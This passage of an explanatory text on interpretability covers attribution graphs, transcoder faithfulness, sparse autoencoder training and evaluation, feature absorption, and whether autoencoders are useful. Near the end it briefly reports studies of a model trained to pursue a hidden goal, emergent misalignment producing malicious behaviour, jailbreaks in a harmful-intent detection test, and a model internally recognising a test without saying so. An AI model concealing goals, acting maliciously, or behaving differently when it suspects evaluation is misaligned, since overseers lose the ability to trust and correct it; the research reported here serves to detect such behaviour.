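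The program then computes the links with backward passes. For each target latent, it starts from the latent's encoder vector and runs backwards through the original model, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors. It takes the dot product of the result with each earlier latent's decoder vector and multiplies by the earlier latent's activation. This extends the earlier formula to links that pass through attention heads. A short prompt can produce millions of links.

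Pruning makes the graph small enough to read. The program takes the absolute value of each link and divides by the total going into the same target. If the pre-activation of 1.6 comes from links of 1.0, 0.9 and −0.3, the absolute values add up to 2.2, and the first link's share is 1.0/2.2, or about 0.45. If that target in turn has a 0.5 share of the input to the answer, the two-step path has a strength of 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.23. With all the shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

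B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. Lowering the node threshold gives a tidier graph but leaves out more of the computation. For one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from latents and tokens rather than errors or pruned nodes, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58.

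Researchers then group latents that play the same role into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three latents responded to different forms of the word "digital", but only the word's first letter mattered, so researchers grouped them into one supernode. The grouping is mostly manual, and different people may group the same latents differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of it.

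In McDougall's exercises, learners write the central steps themselves, without Neuronpedia or existing graph software. They add the hooks, run the backward passes that produce the links and write the pruning code. They then use circuit-tracer, an open-source library, to study supernodes and run causal experiments. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the library's development with Decode Research (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present it as a replacement for complex tools spread across several libraries. According to its documentation, the library's main tutorial runs on free cloud hardware.

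### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues introduce the method with a one-line prompt that asks for the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". It could do this by working out the state first or by using a memorised association between the two cities, and the graph contains both routes. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with others for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

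To test the graph, the researchers fixed the labels and groups, then changed latents and observed the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the group that promotes capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting that general group made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

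The change in the answer is stronger evidence than the changes inside the model. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They also usually had to push latents to negative values, because setting them to zero often changed too little. The swap shows that the California latents can redirect the answer in the expected way, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas rather than the shortcut.

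The joint replication found the same two routes in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. But the Dallas example is a selected success, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt. A graph can trace how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding the model's general method for addition requires comparing many prompts.

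### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen's team tested the links more broadly by switching off every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The team also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they became less similar over further layers. A link between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

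A replacement model can give the same answers as the original by a different method, so high agreement on outputs doesn't show that the two work the same way. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for the smallest Qwen3 model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. The paper concludes from this that poor transcoders weren't the reason it failed to find a certain circuit, but agreement on outputs isn't enough to rule them out.

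*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a transcoder trained to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each input and treats no example specially. When one example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent just for that example, because memorising it needed fewer active latents. Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original network's largely removed this latent. Olah presents these results as preliminary.

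*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a problem specific to cross-layer transcoders, which can turn a multi-step computation into a set of one-step shortcuts. The researchers built a two-layer network that first checks whether the two members of each pair differ, then checks whether both pairs passed. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but used no latents in the second layer, while per-layer transcoders kept the second step.

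The sparsity penalty encourages this because it rises more when another latent activates than when an already active latent writes to more layers. Four equally long decoder vectors add only about twice as much to the penalty as one.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 continues the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering them changed the verb form in an invented licence too. The cross-layer graph looked like memorisation alone. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer graph could be right.

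This failure hides intermediate steps rather than adding false ones, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step. There is more reason to doubt the direct path from Dallas to "Austin", because a two-step route collapsed into one would look the same.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that a graph explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful, which matching outputs cannot establish. The paper acknowledges that researchers also measure the effects of interventions on the original model. Anthropic's researchers raised much the same objection in 2025, and they treat the graphs as hypotheses to test with such experiments. Olah adds that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model because it must reproduce the model's real activations one layer at a time. This constraint is weaker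 for cross-layer transcoders, which can predict a late layer's output from latents computed much earlier.

If graphs are mainly a source of hypotheses, they should be compared with sources that take less work. The joint replication lists several, including linear probes, reading a model's written reasoning, and trying a well-chosen set of prompts. It argues that graphs can suggest more detailed mechanisms than prompting does, as they did for addition, but it leaves open which practical tasks need that much detail.

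## Training an autoencoder, judging it, and its known failures

The dashboards, steering vectors and graphs described so far depend on autoencoders and transcoders that someone else trained. McDougall's exercises teach how training works by going back to Anthropic's toy model of superposition, where learners know the true features.

### The training loss

In the basic toy example, five features share two dimensions. An SAE with five latents should end up with one decoder vector along each feature's direction. Training minimises

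loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations, weighted by λ. The decoder vectors must have unit length, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing x̂ by doubling every decoder vector and halving every activation. In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's alternative, which multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector and rescales the vectors to unit length after training.

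The activation x = (1.2, 1.6) has length 2. A single latent along (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it exactly with an activation of 2, giving a sparsity penalty of 2.0. Two latents along the axes also reconstruct it exactly, but they need activations of 1.2 and 1.6, giving a penalty of 2.8. The penalty therefore favours latents along directions in which the data often lie.

The penalty also makes activations too small, which researchers call shrinkage. With the single latent, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the latent settles at 1.9 instead of 2.

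Training can also leave dead latents. If a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, ReLU always outputs zero, so the latent receives no gradient and can't recover. Resampling gives such latents new weights, typically pointing towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. This works well on the toy model but is slow on a real one. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom recalls that the loss jumped after each resampling and took a long time to settle. An SAE with about 50,000 latents needed a billion tokens and around 20 hours of training.

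Bloom's released SAEs, with half as many latents, took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens. He at first credited the drop in dead latents to ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes dead latents towards whatever the SAE has failed to reconstruct. After someone pointed out the bug in his implementation, he investigated and concluded that the smaller dictionary accounted for some of the drop. Instead of ghost gradients, Conerly and colleagues apply a small penalty to latents that don't fire, and set the initial biases so that every latent fires at a chosen rate.

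The toy model is a limited guide to problems like these. McDougall has commented that it often has too much symmetry and too little complexity, and that ARENA includes it mostly to illustrate key concepts.

### Training on a real model

To train an SAE with SAELens, the user chooses a language model, a site and layer, a dataset, a width and a way of enforcing sparsity. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's training guide for the library, uses TinyStories-1L, the model trained on children's stories, as its example. It trains 16,384 latents on the model's 1,024-dimensional MLP output, using about 123 million tokens. The L1 penalty starts at zero and reaches full strength after 5% of training, which gives the latents time to become useful before the penalty can stop them from activating.

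The MLP output of TinyStories-1L is also the first of the chapter's four training cases. The second is the attention output of a two-layer model that has no MLPs. The third is the residual stream of Gemma-2B, and the SAE trained on it is the closest of the four to those researchers use in practice. The fourth is an MLP layer of OthelloGPT. The board position is known after every move, so researchers can test whether a latent tracks something real about the game.

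The activation function determines which latents stay on. Suppose an SAE has three latents, with pre-activations of 3.0, 0.9 and 0.4 on one token and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the next:

| Activation function | Latents kept on the first token | Latents kept on the second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| TopK, two per token | 3.0, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6 |
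| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 0.5 | 3.0, 0.9 | 0.6 |

ReLU removes only negative values, so it relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity. TopK needs no penalty, but it keeps the same number of latents on a simple token as on a complicated one. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents per token across a batch. Since a user may want to run a single prompt, SAELens converts a trained BatchTopK SAE to JumpReLU.

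JumpReLU is harder to train because a tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, so training has to substitute an artificial slope near the threshold. Anthropic's version also replaces the L1 penalty with one that levels off as the activation f grows. For a unit-length decoder vector, the penalty is tanh(4f), which is 0.38 for an activation of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for activations of both 1 and 2, so it does little to shrink strong activations.

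Decode Research labels the ReLU and TopK versions "legacy" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU, though it still considers ReLU with an L1 penalty a good starting point for understanding SAEs. According to the guide, training a decent SAE for a real language model usually takes a matter of hours on one A100 data-centre chip.

### Reading the scores

Once the true features are unknown, a trainer has to rely on indirect measures. Bloom published these for his GPT-2 Small SAEs, and three of the twelve show how to read them:

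| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Live latents | Loss with the SAE in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 100% | 3.45 |

At layer 8, an average of 65 latents out of about 25,000 are active on each token, and together they account for 92.57% of the variance in the activations. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raises GPT-2's loss by about 0.15, from a baseline of about 3.3, so the model gives the correct next token about 14% less probability on (geometric) average.

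Variance explained doesn't reliably predict this damage. The SAE for layer 3 explains more variance than the one for layer 8 but raises the loss more, presumably because some small parts of an activation strongly affect later layers.

Many papers report loss recovered instead:

loss recovered = (loss with activation removed − loss with SAE) / (loss with activation removed − original loss)

If removing the activation at layer 8 raised the loss to 10, the SAE would recover 6.55/6.7, or 98%. If removing it raised the loss only to 5.3, the same SAE would recover 1.85/2.0, or about 93%. The first score is higher only because removing the activation raised the loss more.

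Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that even small increases in loss are serious. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the replies, Nanda agreed with the general point but said that converting loss to computing power is difficult, and that he prefers to report the change in loss itself.

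An SAE with no dead latents can still be poor, because a latent that fires all the time also counts as live. Bloom found that latents active on more than one token in a hundred, or one in ten, generally seemed uninterpretable but helped reconstruction a great deal. These latents had made the statistics for some of his earlier runs misleadingly good, so he plots how often each latent fires. In a good SAE, most latents fire between once in a thousand and once in a hundred thousand tokens, and few fire much more or less often.

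Tests of interpretability have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built SAEs in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored about as well as fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The trained SAEs may still have learned real features, but scores like these can't establish that. A new SAE's score of 0.90 means little without a random baseline to compare it with.

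### Feature absorption

One well-understood failure follows directly from the loss. Let p be the feature "starts with S" and c the feature "is the word *short*", represented by perpendicular unit vectors. Since c never occurs without p, the SAE receives either p alone or p + c.

With one latent for each feature, p + c requires two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second latent's decoder vector is instead (p + c)/√2, that latent can reproduce p + c by itself with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact, so training favours the merged version.

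For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must stay off when the word is "short". An encoder vector of p − c does this because it gives 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. The latent's decoder vector is still p, and its top-activating texts still all start with S, so an ordinary dashboard doesn't show the gap. Penalising the number of active latents strengthens the incentive, because the merged version activates one latent instead of two.

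*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this failure and reproduced it in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

They then looked for it in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by asking for the first letters of words. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the full activation vector. One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many relevant cases it catches.) The latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it.

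A different latent, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead. It was only a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of this latent that lay along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect, so the latent for "short" was supplying the first letter.

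Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Reducing sparsity doesn't solve the problem, because latents in SAEs with a high L0 tended to fire on too many words that didn't start with the right letter. The published rates are probably underestimates, since the test counts a case only when the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent has a dominant effect.

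A word's first letter is unimportant in itself, but it can be checked objectively, which makes a latent's gaps easy to find. A latent that seems to detect deception could have similar gaps that nobody notices, such as missing one particular kind of deception while firing on all the others.

Tying each latent's encoder and decoder vectors, so that they are identical, would rule out the solution above, because p and p − c differ. But Anthropic's researchers had found that separate vectors helped SAEs distinguish similar features. McDougall suggested that tying the vectors seems to fix so many problems in toy models because those models are too simple to show this benefit.

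### Splitting, disagreement and Matryoshka training

Absorption is related to feature splitting, the tendency of wider SAEs to break up general latents. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". This split does little harm, since a user can find both latents and combine them.

Splitting undermines the idea that an SAE reveals the model's basic units. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Bloom, Nanda and others published *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* in 2025.

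The latents an SAE learns also vary between training runs, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports. If one SAE has no latent for a concept, the model may still represent it. Training a second SAE from a different random initialization is a useful check on any conclusion that depends on a particular latent.

Matryoshka training is meant to keep general latents intact. For example, an SAE with 16,384 latents might have to reconstruct each activation three times, using all its latents, only the first 8,192, and only the first 4,096. Training minimizes the sum of the three losses.

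In the earlier example, suppose the smallest group has a latent for p but none for "short". On p + c, this group's squared error is 2 if the p latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does. Training on the smaller reconstruction therefore pushes the p latent to fire on "short", which training an ordinary SAE does not do.

The remedy can cause another problem, which researchers call feature hedging. Tilting the p latent's decoder vector towards c further reduces the smallest group's error, so the general latent can pick up part of a specific feature. Decode Research warns that Matryoshka SAEs are more prone to hedging, especially when the inner groups are very narrow, and that they take longer to train. Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the Matryoshka loss for Gemma Scope 2, together with a penalty on latents that fire too often.

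### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

An imperfect SAE could still be worth having if it did something simpler tools couldn't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including McDougall, published the results in 2025.

The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The final test therefore used different datasets and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) from those in training. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking the model to put it in capital letters.

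Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and finetuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

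SAE latents did help in one way, by exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which the team removed before the comparison. Removing them may have improved the linear probes' results too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at finding such flaws in datasets. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that SAE classifiers didn't consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions, and that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

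Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, though they didn't consider them useless. Nanda's description of a fad is also limited in scope. It covers small improvements to the architecture and papers that apply SAEs to a task just to see what happens. He still encouraged work on specific flaws (he cited Matryoshka SAEs) and the use of SAEs to explore behaviour researchers don't yet understand.

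The best evidence for SAEs comes from that kind of exploration. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. The researchers also found that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative, so the result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appeared. But such a search requires access to the training data, which an outside investigator may not have.

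Another example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in general. Wang and colleagues traced this to SAE latents associated with film villains. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples of the concept, and nobody would have known in advance to collect examples of villains. This also explains why SAEs did badly in Google DeepMind's test, where the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had thousands of labelled prompts.

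In December 2025 Nanda, McDougall and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, presenting it as a tool for other researchers and repeating that its own fundamental work on SAEs was a lower priority.

Anthropic was still developing SAEs in 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool and introduce turn-averaged SAEs. But SAEs now have a competitor for exploratory work, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.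 Like SAEs, this method needs no labelled examples, but it gives the user sentences instead of a list of latents. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful.

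Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, confirmed a wider change at Anthropic on 3 December. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes methods that read activations more urgent. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents of unwanted behaviour, which often means working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

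In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether models need this kind of decomposition. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that individual neurons in modern models are mostly understandable. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

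Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations a researcher looks. If the figures hold up, researchers could study MLP layers without an SAE. The figures are less relevant to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and is where Bloom's SAEs and many of Google DeepMind's operate.
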